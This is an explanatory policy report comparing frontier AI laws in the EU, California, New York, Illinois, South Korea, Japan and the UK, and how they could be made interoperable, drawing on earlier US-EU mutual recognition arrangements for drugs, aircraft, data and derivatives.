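# Interoperable or identical AI rules: how the US, the EU and other regulators can coordinate thresholds, verification and investment screening

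## What is the difference between identical rules and interoperable rules?

Governments can coordinate their rules on artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad ways. They can harmonise them, meaning that two or more jurisdictions adopt the same substantive rule. Or they can make them interoperable, meaning that the rules stay different but a company can reuse the work it did for one set of rules to meet another. The choice matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A few companies build these models and release them worldwide, while California, the European Union (EU), South Korea and others each write their own law for them.

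### One model, four jurisdictions

A developer with annual revenue above $500 million might release one new model in California, the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea on the same day. Its central safety document would be a safety framework, which describes how the developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample that the research organisation METR wrote for a hypothetical developer, covers how to identify and analyse risks and which ones to accept.

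California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the developer to publish such a framework on its website and comply with it. In the EU, a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to write a framework and notify the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. A developer that does not sign may demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). South Korea's law may require a risk management plan, according to the law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The UK relied on persuasion, and in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*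 its government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies before its 2023 summit. When the EU's Code appeared in July 2025, the experts who had chaired its drafting remarked that the UK's AI Security Institute had no regulation to enforce.

The developer therefore writes up much the same work for three legal regimes and chooses what to tell the fourth government. The required contents differ somewhat. The EU's Code, for instance, calls for estimates of when the developer's models will exceed the highest risk tier they have reached so far, which is not among California's ten required topics.

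Whether the heaviest duties apply depends largely on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs; multiplying two decimal numbers is one such operation. California and South Korea set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations and the EU at 10²⁵, so a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations exceeds all three. (South Korea also applies other criteria, listed in the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.) The thresholds count total operations, however fast they are performed. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second would take about 3,200 years to reach 10²⁶, and ten thousand such chips would take about 116 days to reach the same total. The abbreviation "FLOPs" is easily mistaken for a measure of speed. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, for example, gives the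 Korean threshold in operations per second.

### Degrees of coordination

Several arrangements lie between four unconnected filings and one common law. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?*, describes them as a continuum of complementary mechanisms, so governments can use several at once. It also identifies three kinds of costs that differing rules impose on traders: finding out what each rule requires, adapting the product, and proving conformity to each administration. The table shows eight degrees of co-operation, from loosest to tightest, as applied to the developer's safety framework.

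| Degree | What the developer files | Who decides whether it suffices | What each government gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information exchange | A separate document for each regulator | Each regulator alone | Staff time and some control over information |
| Shared vocabulary | Separate documents using the same defined terms | Each regulator alone | Its own definitions |
| Common evidence format | The same evidence, in one layout, to every regulator | Each regulator, under its own rule | Its own forms |
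| Incorporation of a standard by reference | One framework built to an international standard, plus local additions | Each regulator, against text from a standards body | Drafting of the technical detail |
| Deemed compliance | The framework written for a named outside rule, plus any declaration the clause requires | The local authority, using the outside rule as its yardstick | Insistence on its own text |
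| Equivalence decision | The framework required at home | The home regulator, once the host has approved the home regime | Direct supervision, until it revokes the decision |
| Mutual recognition | One framework with one approval or test result | The home regulator or an accredited body | The right to repeat the check |
| Harmonisation | One framework under one rule | A joint body, or each regulator applying the same text | The freedom to set a different rule |

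Information exchange takes little effort and is easy to leave. APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, lists as one advantage that each economy can still change its policy without consulting the other. Confidentiality limits what regulators can share. SB 53 lets California's officials pass reports of critical safety incidents to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it doesn't list foreign regulators. The EU's AI Office can read a developer's published framework, as anyone can, but this provision gives it no access to the confidential reports.

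Shared definitions can also spare developers from revising their risk assessments for each jurisdiction. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, uses the same definition. A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, sets the threshold at 100 people. A developer that based its risk assessment on the higher number would have to revisit it for California, even if both laws required the same document.

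Common formats make it easier for developers to show compliance, while each regulator still makes its own judgement. California's SB 53 already accepts the required model disclosures inside a system card, the document that developers commonly publish with a model to describe its testing and limits. Illinois requires the risk summaries in machine-readable form, while California and New York do not, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A developer could reuse the Illinois version in the other two states, but a plain web page written for California would not meet the Illinois requirement.

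Incorporation by reference means that a law cites a standard written elsewhere, such as ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The frontier AI rules have not gone this far so far. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards, but does not name one that would suffice. Under the EU's Code, signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" to the extent that these cover its provisions. How much control legislators give up depends on which edition a law cites. Citing a dated edition fixes the content, but citing the latest edition lets the standards body change developers' duties without a parliamentary vote.

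Deemed compliance goes further, because meeting a named outside rule counts as meeting the local one. Under the "Interoperability" section of the Illinois Act, a state agency designates federal laws, regulations or guidance that are substantially equivalent to the state's own requirements on incident reporting, catastrophic risk and independent audits. The developer declares that it will rely on one of them. The Act then treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it meets the federal standard. Any failure to meet that standard violates the Illinois Act, so the state can still punish the developer. California's deemed-compliance clause covers only incident reporting, so a developer can't use it to meet the state's safety framework requirement.

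Both clauses refer only to federal rules. The separate Illinois bill, which is not yet law, would protect developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. A developer with a substantially similar safety protocol could qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. Of these texts, the bill comes closest to letting developers use one framework in both the US and the EU.

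An equivalence decision concerns a whole foreign regime rather than one developer's choice. The EU uses such decisions widely in finance. According to the European Commission's *What the EU is doing and why*, the Commission checks that the foreign rules are legally binding, that competent authorities supervise them effectively, and that they achieve the same results as the EU's. It can grant equivalence in part, for a limited time or on conditions. If EU law gave the Commission the same power over frontier models, California's duty to publish a framework would pass the first test. The second would be harder to pass, since the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties but no official has to approve the framework. A framework published voluntarily in the UK would fail the first test, however good its contents, because it isn't legally required.

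ECMI (2020), a research institute on capital markets, called market access based on equivalence "inherently unstable" because the Commission decides alone and can withdraw its decision at any time. That freedom appeals to a regulator unsure how a foreign AI law will work in practice. Trade treaties sometimes contain a weaker commitment. The UK Government's *UK-India CETA Chapter 7 Technical Barriers to Trade* obliges each side only to "give positive consideration" to accepting the other's differing technical regulations as equivalent.

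Mutual recognition binds both sides, usually under an agreement, and takes two forms. In the stronger form, the EU would accept the developer's framework because it was lawful in California. The OECD finds this rare outside the EU itself and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. In the more common form, an accredited body in California would check the framework against the EU's rules, and the AI Office would accept the result. The developer would still face two sets of rules but would avoid a second check. Such agreements take substantial resources to negotiate and maintain, and the OECD reports that they work only where the rules already differ little and the regulators trust each other, though it acknowledges that systematic evidence is limited. On that evidence, mutual recognition is a poor way to get around divergent AI laws, because regulators would first need much of the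 shared vocabulary and common standards.

Harmonisation removes divergence by giving jurisdictions the same rules. They can copy a neighbour's rule, write one together (with or without a joint institution) or adopt an international body's text. Illinois copied California only in part. Its Act requires a safety framework to cover the same ten topics as California's, but the Senate text gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and adds a yearly independent audit that SB 53 lacks. The OECD warns that even fully common rules do not guarantee common enforcement. Governments that adopt them also give up some sovereignty, some fit with local conditions and some room to experiment. Room to experiment is especially important in AI safety because nobody yet knows which rules work.

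### Interoperability as a policy goal

Writers on AI policy use "interoperability" less strictly. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, define regulatory interoperability as "the intentional overlap and consistency between rules", meant to ease trade, lower barriers for new entrants and discourage firms from shopping for a lenient regulator. They distinguish it from technical interoperability, the ability of systems, services and platforms to connect with one another, as when one company's AI agent works with another's.

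A footnote in their report treats harmonisation and interoperability as effectively the same concept, but their best illustration depends on the difference. Standard shipping containers cross borders whatever the speed limit and whichever side of the road trucks drive on. A country need only avoid rules that shut the system out, such as an incompatible container size. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, also blurs the line in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), where interoperability "does not mean identical rules everywhere" but does include harmonisation. The distinction is worth keeping because a government can accept a shared standard without agreeing to adopt other countries' rules.

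Faveri and colleagues list four obstacles:

- **Clashing jurisdictions.** The EU's AI Act reaches companies outside the EU, and US states differ with one another and with the federal government.
- **Obsolescence.** The technology changes faster than the rules, most recently with the move from chatbots to agents that act for their users.
- **Limited focus.** Current laws hold developers and deployers accountable but do little to give users rights of their own, such as moving their data between AI agents.
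- **Neglect of technical interoperability.** No hard law requires AI systems to connect, and companies have reasons to keep them closed.

The first two are directly relevant to the developer with one model and four jurisdictions. The third is more a criticism of what the laws contain than a reason why they cannot work together, and the fourth is about competition between products.

They also argue that fragmentation favours large firms, which can afford to comply many times over. That is plausible for AI products in general, but less so for frontier models. California's framework duty applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the chairs of the EU's safety chapter drafted it on the assumption that 5 to 15 providers would fall under it. The report also cites an APEC finding that effective digital trade rules raise digitally ordered and deliverable trade by 11 to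 44 per cent in successive years. The same team's shorter article, *The Need for and Pathways to AI Regulatory and Technical Interoperability* (2025), presents that range as a possible gain for cross-border AI services. Neither version measures the effect of coordinating safety rules for the largest models. A stronger argument for coordinating those rules may be that several regulators with few qualified staff are examining the same handful of models.

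### Why coordination differs for investment and exports

Besides regulating models, governments control advanced AI through investment screening and export control, which serve other purposes, fall under other laws and are usually run by other ministries. A model regulator judges whether a model is safe enough, whoever owns the developer. Governments use inbound screening to decide whether a particular foreign investor should gain influence over a domestic company. In the United States, an interagency committee chaired by the Treasury reviews such deals, while in the EU national governments make the final decision. Governments use outbound screening to decide whether domestic money should fund sensitive technology abroad, and export control to decide which goods and know-how may leave the country and who may receive them. The US Commerce Department licenses most exports of advanced chips,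 while EU countries issue their own licences under a common EU regulation.

An investment screening decision cannot be reused across borders the way a safety framework can, because the framework's contents stay the same in every country. An investor that poses no threat to Portugal may pose one to the United States, perhaps because the target company is next door to a military supplier, and some of the evidence may be secret. Screening authorities therefore coordinate mainly by warning one another about investors and aligning their timetables and questions, while each government makes its own decision.

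The case for identical rules is much stronger for export controls than for safety frameworks. If one country bans the sale of a chip-making machine and another producer country allows it, the buyer goes to the second country, and the first loses the sale without gaining any security. Partners that make the same critical goods therefore need closely matching control lists.

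## What do the main frontier AI rules require, and do they conflict?

A developer can usually comply with every frontier AI law at once. The EU, California, New York and Illinois all require developers to assess severe risks and explain how they manage them, although the laws differ in which models and risks they cover. Direct conflicts are more likely to come from national security orders, which can forbid a developer from sharing a model that a safety regulator wants to examine.

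The table shows each rule's status in December 2026. Its dates follow the laws themselves because commentaries disagree. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an August 2026 comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives SB 53's start date as January 2027, a year too late. SB 53 doesn't state a start date, but bills from an ordinary California session normally take effect the following 1 January, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) gives 1 January 2026.

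| Rule | When it applies | Who enforces it | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, chapter on general-purpose models | Duties from 2 August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | From 1 January 2026 | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Attorney General and an office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
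| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Attorney General and the state emergency management agency | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| US federal testing framework | Finished in August 2026; voluntary | No one | None |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | From 22 January 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
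| Japan's AI Promotion Act | In full from 1 September 2025 | No one, though the government can investigate and advise | None |

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act divides general-purpose models into two tiers. Every provider must document how it built and tested its model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of systemic-risk models, the Act's category for the most capable ones, must also evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. CSIS notes that the Act words these extra duties broadly and leaves the detail to the Code of Practice.

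The Code names four risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other risks, such as those to fundamental rights. They must bring in outside evaluators unless the model resembles one already considered safe enough or they can't find suitable experts. Companies objected to this because the Act accepts internal evaluation.

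The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, fine the provider, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. California, New York and Illinois have given their regulators no comparable power to take a model off the market. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so the Act is not a licensing system.

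That power matters when a developer's own judgement is the only other safeguard. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a limited set of vetted organisations because the model can find software vulnerabilities. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that decision, and that another company might have released the model. Since August, the Commission has at least been able to act against such a model once it is on the EU market.

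### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 turns a developer's own promises into legal duties. A large developer must publish its safety framework and release a transparency report with each new frontier model. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, the Attorney General can seek a penalty if the developer breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about it. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. However, it doesn't set a minimum level of safety, so a developer could comply by writing an undemanding framework and following it.

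California had earlier considered a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and placed duties on operators of computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A California State Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as much narrower and "very light-touch".

New York also softened its law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to revise it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments align the Act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, lists the same ten topics for a safety framework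 as California's law, in the same order. New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic, while California requires them to describe how they "approach" it. How much the different wording matters may depend on a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which can write regulations and require further reports.

New York also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which identifies their main owners and contacts. Developers must renew the statement every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The Act does not make the statement conditional on a safety test, so the requirement works as a registration rather than a licence.

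Illinois adopted most of both laws and added a compulsory annual audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Act contains California's framework duty and a disclosure statement like New York's, which developers must renew every year.

Under the Illinois Act, a large developer must summarise the risk assessments it conducted under its safety framework from 1 January 2027, but the Act doesn't require the framework itself until 1 January 2028. This gap will affect few developers, because California and New York will already require a framework.

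Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and, in effect, a national standard, because frontier developers operate in all three states. Levi and colleagues see an "emerging patchwork". The duties are similar enough for a developer to meet them with nearly the same documents, but the laws are administered separately. Three state offices will each receive their own risk summaries and incident reports, two of them will also collect disclosure statements and fees, and New York's office can add its own requirements.

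More states may follow. When CSIS finished its analysis in June 2026, a Massachusetts bill closely resembled California's law, while a Michigan bill would also have covered cheaper models from developers with large overall computing budgets.

### Federal policy in the United States

The US federal government wants to test frontier models before release, but it doesn't require developers to take part. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The order covers only cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model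 to trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or preclearance.

The White House met its 1 August deadline for the AI framework but would not disclose the framework's contents or when companies would start to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The text was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). This secrecy hinders interoperability because a European regulator can't decide whether to accept work done under a framework it can't read.

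Later that month the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", together with an industry accord. At the announcement, the vice president spoke in favour of working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

The administration has also tried to stop the states from regulating. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the legal news site Mondaq. The order created a task force to bring lawsuits and raised the possibility of withholding federal funds from states with "onerous" AI laws.

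An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration still has to persuade the courts or Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reported that the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado, but that case concerns an algorithmic discrimination law, which has little in common with the frontier model laws.

US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. The draft would require third-party audits, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection, according to the accounting firm EY (2026). It would also suspend state laws on AI development for three years. CSIS observes that the draft's safety provisions follow the pattern the states had already set. If Congress enacted such a bill, developers would keep most of their current duties but owe them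 to one authority, and the EU could negotiate with a single American counterpart.

### The UK, Japan and South Korea

Of these three countries, only South Korea has binding safety duties for the largest models. Its AI Basic Act requires their developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and set up a system for responding to safety incidents, but the maximum fine is too small to worry a frontier developer. Under Japan's AI Promotion Act, companies are expected to co-operate with government policy and the government can investigate harmful uses, but the Act contains no fines.

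The UK relies on voluntary commitments. In May 2024, it co-hosted a summit with South Korea that produced the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 companies have signed, according to CSIS. The signatories promised, among other things, to withhold any model whose risks they judged unacceptable.

### What nine frameworks have in common

CSIS compared nine documents on frontier AI. Six are American state bills: the three enacted laws, the Michigan and Massachusetts proposals, and the vetoed SB 1047. The others are the safety chapter of the EU's Code, the Seoul commitments and a transparency framework that Anthropic proposed. CSIS chose Anthropic's proposal over other companies' internal policies because Anthropic wrote it as a recommendation to legislators while they were debating the main state bills. For each document, CSIS recorded which safety measures it contained, whom it bound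 and which models and risks it covered.

All nine documents call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it (possibly with redactions), and assess and reduce the risks of their models. Every document except Anthropic's also includes security measures, such as protecting a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its outputs). More demanding measures have mostly failed. No bill after SB 1047 requires a full shutdown capability, and New York's legislators removed a ban on deploying high-risk models from the RAISE Act.

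The sample makes this agreement look broader than it is. Six of the nine documents come from US states that borrowed from one another, and none is an Asian statute. The method is also better at recording whether a measure is present than how demanding it is. For example, California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish the framework itself, with redactions where necessary, while the EU's Code asks for a summary, and only where publishing it would help to assess or reduce systemic risks.

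CSIS found four differences in scope, one of which is who has duties. SB 1047 would have bound computing providers and auditors as well as developers, while the laws in California and New York bind only developers. The EU adds light duties for companies that retrain someone else's model. Illinois also specifies what auditors must include in their reports. CSIS warns that auditors could face penalties, but the penalty section of the Illinois Act names only large developers.

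EU law also covers more models than the American laws do, because its compute threshold is a tenth of theirs and the AI Office can designate smaller models directly. Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above the American threshold in May 2026 and around fifteen more that exceeded only the EU's.

The remaining differences are in which risks a developer must assess and which harms count as serious. The enacted state laws cover weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. The EU adds societal risks such as large-scale manipulation. New York, California and Illinois share a definition of catastrophic risk that covers only mass casualties and very large losses. In the EU, a single death, a violation of fundamental rights or serious harm to the environment can be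 a serious incident. These definitions serve somewhat different purposes, since the American one is mainly used to determine which risks developers plan for and the European one to determine which events they report. Even so, a developer has to watch for many more kinds of harm in the EU.

### Duplication, different evidence and true conflict

Some of these differences are harder to manage than others. When rules duplicate each other, a developer that meets the stricter rule also meets the other. For example, New York requires a developer to keep the unredacted version of a published document for five years. CSIS gives the EU's retention period as ten years, so a developer that keeps everything for ten years satisfies both. Illinois also requires machine-readable risk summaries, which is duplication because the other states accept the same file.

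In other cases, two laws impose the same duty but require different evidence. Suppose a developer tests whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. If it has signed the EU's Code, it sends the AI Office a detailed model report with the results and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. For California, it publishes a summary of its assessment, based on the state's definition of catastrophic risk. The public summary would not be detailed enough for the AI Office, and a confidential report would not satisfy California's duty to publish, so the developer can run the tests once but has to write up the results twice. Similarly, Illinois's annual audit checks the company's compliance, while the EU's outside evaluations check the model.

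Two rules truly conflict when a developer cannot obey both and keep its model on both markets. According to CSIS, the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked people who were not US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Suppose such a directive covered a model already on sale in the EU, and the AI Office demanded access for its staff to evaluate it. The AI Act gives the Commission that power, but the developer could not comply without breaking American law.

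This example is hypothetical, and the two governments might find a solution. The AI Act allows the Commission to appoint independent experts, who could be American, but the AI Office would then have to rely on results its own staff could not check. The developer could also withdraw the model from the EU, though European users would then lose access to it.

Conflicts between the safety laws themselves are harder to find. Most of these laws require developers to assess, record and disclose, and a developer can nearly always disclose more. All three state laws also allow redactions that protect national security or that federal law requires. California's SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract or where federal law overrides it.

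Duplication is therefore the most common kind of difference. It includes the differences over models, risks, retention periods and the renewal of disclosure statements, most of those over incident deadlines, and almost all of those among the three states. Differences in evidence are the next most common and arise mainly between the EU and the states. However, this ranking is based on the number of rules, not their effect on developers. A single true conflict could keep a model out of Europe, while a long list of duplicated duties might only require a frontier developer to hire some extra staff.

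### Why the rules converged

CSIS points out that the first internationally influential document on frontier AI was President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023. The order's compute threshold became the reference point for most state bills, and the EU's negotiators used it as a benchmark while drafting their own rules. CSIS therefore thinks the similarity between the rules is probably not mainly due to the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe.

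CSIS argues instead that the rules developed side by side, with many of the same people involved. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 in California and began chairing a working group for the EU's Code shortly after the veto. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice-chair of another of the Code's working groups and co-wrote the report that California used as the basis for SB 53. Many of the same civil society organisations took part on both sides of the Atlantic, as did the main developers, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

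US state rules are similar in large part because states copied text directly. CSIS suggests that the final version of California's SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", after which New York and Massachusetts moved quickly towards the same text. The nearly identical lists of framework topics in California, New York and Illinois support this.

The evidence for transatlantic influence is weaker, because it shows that the same people were present but not which ideas they carried from one text to another. The EU published its Code two months before California enacted SB 53, so some European influence is possible. A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly is at least one clear case of such influence, because it refers to the EU's safety requirements.

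The state laws contain good evidence that companies adopted safety frameworks before the law required them. The California and New York legislatures both declared in their statutes that the major developers had already made these frameworks an industry best practice. The legislatures made the practice compulsory because not all developers were providing consistent and sufficient information.

This history makes interoperability easier, since each law requires a document that the large developers were already writing. It also means that agreement among the laws is poor evidence that they are strict enough. CSIS describes the shared measures as a "minimum common denominator". It cites a 2025 Future of Life Institute assessment in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. SaferAI,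 which rates companies' risk management, gave the best of them a score of 34 per cent.

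## What happened when the US and the EU tried mutual recognition before?

The United States and the EU have tried to rely on each other's regulators in product testing, aircraft certification, personal data and derivatives clearing. Recognition held up best where each side could examine the other's work more closely when trust fell, without ending the arrangement. The EU's data agreements with the United States lacked this option, and the EU's highest court struck down two of them.

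| Case | What the parties recognise | How long it took | Who can withdraw | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product testing | Test results and drug-factory inspections | 21 years for drug inspections to cover every EU country | Either side, for one sector or all | Some regulators would not rely on foreign bodies |
| Aircraft | Certification findings | Agreement in place since 2011 | Either authority can add checks or ground an aircraft | Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes |
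| Personal data | The US regime for companies that join | Three years to replace the last failed agreement | The European Commission, or the EU's courts | US surveillance law and weak legal remedies |
| Derivatives clearing | Each other's rules for clearing houses | More than three years | Each regulator, for its own decision | A dispute over collateral |

### Product testing and drug factories

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition Between the European Community and the United States* (1998) has annexes for six sectors: telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices disturb one another), electrical safety, recreational craft, drug manufacturing and medical devices. Under Article 4 of the framework text, published as *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement*, the parties recognise only the results of tests and inspections, and neither has to accept the other's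 rules. A European laboratory could test a telephone against American requirements, and the American regulator would accept the result.

The duty to accept results began only after a transition period, during which each side checked that the other's procedures gave as much assurance as its own. A regulator could still pull a dangerous product from the market at once, but had to explain its reasons to the other side within 15 days. A party that doubted a laboratory's competence could have the laboratory suspended after about 20 days, even if the joint committees could not agree. Either party could also end a single annex, or the whole agreement, with six months' notice.

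Even with these safeguards, the annexes on electrical safety and medical devices stalled, while those on telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility and recreational craft came into operation. In electrical safety, the US workplace regulator accredits testing laboratories itself and would not accept them just because European governments had approved them. The kind of test probably mattered too. A radio test mostly compares a measurement with a numerical limit, whereas checking a medical device takes more judgement, and the home regulator is blamed if the foreign inspector is careless.

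Mutual recognition took longest for drug factory inspections. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its European counterparts inspect factories for good manufacturing practice, which includes cleanliness, record-keeping and quality control. The original *EC-U.S. MRA Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices (GMPs)* required the two systems to be "sufficiently comparable" for inspection reports to be useful, but did not require identical procedures. Even so, the current annex took effect only on 1 November 2017, according to the FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*.

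The US did much of the work because the FDA had to assess each EU country's authority individually (Pink Sheet, *Germany Joins EU-US Inspections MRA*, 2019). The EU had one agency to assess, and the Commission confirmed the FDA's capability in June 2017 (EMA, *Two additional countries to benefit from EU-US mutual recognition agreement for inspections*). The assessments for all 28 countries took five years and ended with Slovakia on 11 July 2019 (Agence Europe, *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised*).

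What happened in those five years does not explain the period before 2014. The law may be part of the explanation, because Congress did not explicitly authorize the FDA to rely on capable foreign inspectorates until 2012.

Companies also had to wait for the FDA to approve every EU country's authority before they received the full benefit. When it had approved 19, importers into the EU still had to test each batch of medicine, according to RAPS's *US-EU Agreement on GMP Inspections Adds 5 More Member States*. The regulators benefited sooner, because they could send inspectors to riskier factories elsewhere in the world. In 2023 they extended the arrangement to veterinary medicines, for which the FDA has so far approved 18 of the 27 EU countries.

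### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

Under a bilateral safety agreement in force since May 2011 (AIN, 2021), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) build on each other's approvals of whole aircraft designs. The authority in the manufacturer's home territory examines the design in full. The other usually carries out a shorter "validation" (ISHN, *U.S., Europe update aviation safety agreement*, 2017) and then issues its own approval.

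EASA validates some American designs more thoroughly than others. It keeps a list of "safety emphasis items" for large aeroplanes, with entries on multicore processors and on how manufacturers classify the hazard of an aircraft leaving the runway. An American project that affects certain items counts as "non-Basic", and EASA examines it more closely. EASA updates the list as it learns from new designs and from aircraft in service, so it can change how far it relies on the FAA without renegotiating the agreement.

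EASA was reducing its involvement in American projects until 2019. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. American investigators later found that the FAA, whose certification work EASA had relied on, had left much of that work to Boeing employees and had not fully understood the software.

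EASA grounded the Boeing 737 Max on 12 March 2019, a day before the FAA did. City AM's *Boeing 737 Max* reported that EASA then set four conditions for the aircraft's return: no delegation of the decision to the FAA, a broader independent review of the design, a sufficient understanding of the two crashes and adequate training for flight crews. About 20 EASA experts worked on the case for about 20 months. The FAA published its final approval in November 2020, and EASA cleared the aircraft in January 2021.

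That month EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that his agency had been becoming less and less involved in projects the FAA had approved. "We have stopped this trend," he said, according to The National's *Europe pledges closer scrutiny of future US jets*. EASA's closer scrutiny also applies to aircraft from Canada and Brazil.

The agreement survived, and the two authorities have since revised their joint procedures. The latest combined version took effect on 10 June 2025, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement*. Flottau and Broderick reported in *Ky*, an interview with EASA's director, that EASA, the FAA and Boeing also agreed on a road map for certifying the new 777X. The main drawback of EASA's independence was duplicated work, which the agreement had been meant to avoid.

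### Three attempts at a data agreement

For personal data, the EU can recognise a whole foreign regime, and it alone decides whether to keep that recognition. Under EU law, companies can freely send personal data to a country whose protection the European Commission has found "adequate". For the United States, the finding covers only companies that publicly commit to a set of privacy principles, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. The European Commission can suspend, amend, repeal or narrow the current decision (European Commission, 2023), and the EU's courts can annul it.

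The Commission made its first finding, known as Safe Harbour, in July 2000. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance in 2013, the Austrian privacy campaigner Maximillian Schrems complained about Facebook's transfers of his data. The Court of Justice of the European Union declared Safe Harbour invalid (*The Court of Justice declares that the Commission's US Safe Harbour Decision*, 2015). The Commission should have established that US law gave protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, but it had examined only the companies' scheme. That scheme did not bind the US government, and companies had to disregard it whenever it conflicted with national security requirements.

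The replacement, Privacy Shield, lasted four years. It let Europeans complain to an ombudsperson about American surveillance. The same court struck it down in July 2020 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250*, 2020). The judges found that US surveillance programmes went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no rights they could enforce against the US authorities in court. The ombudsperson lacked guarantees of independence and could not issue decisions binding on the intelligence services.

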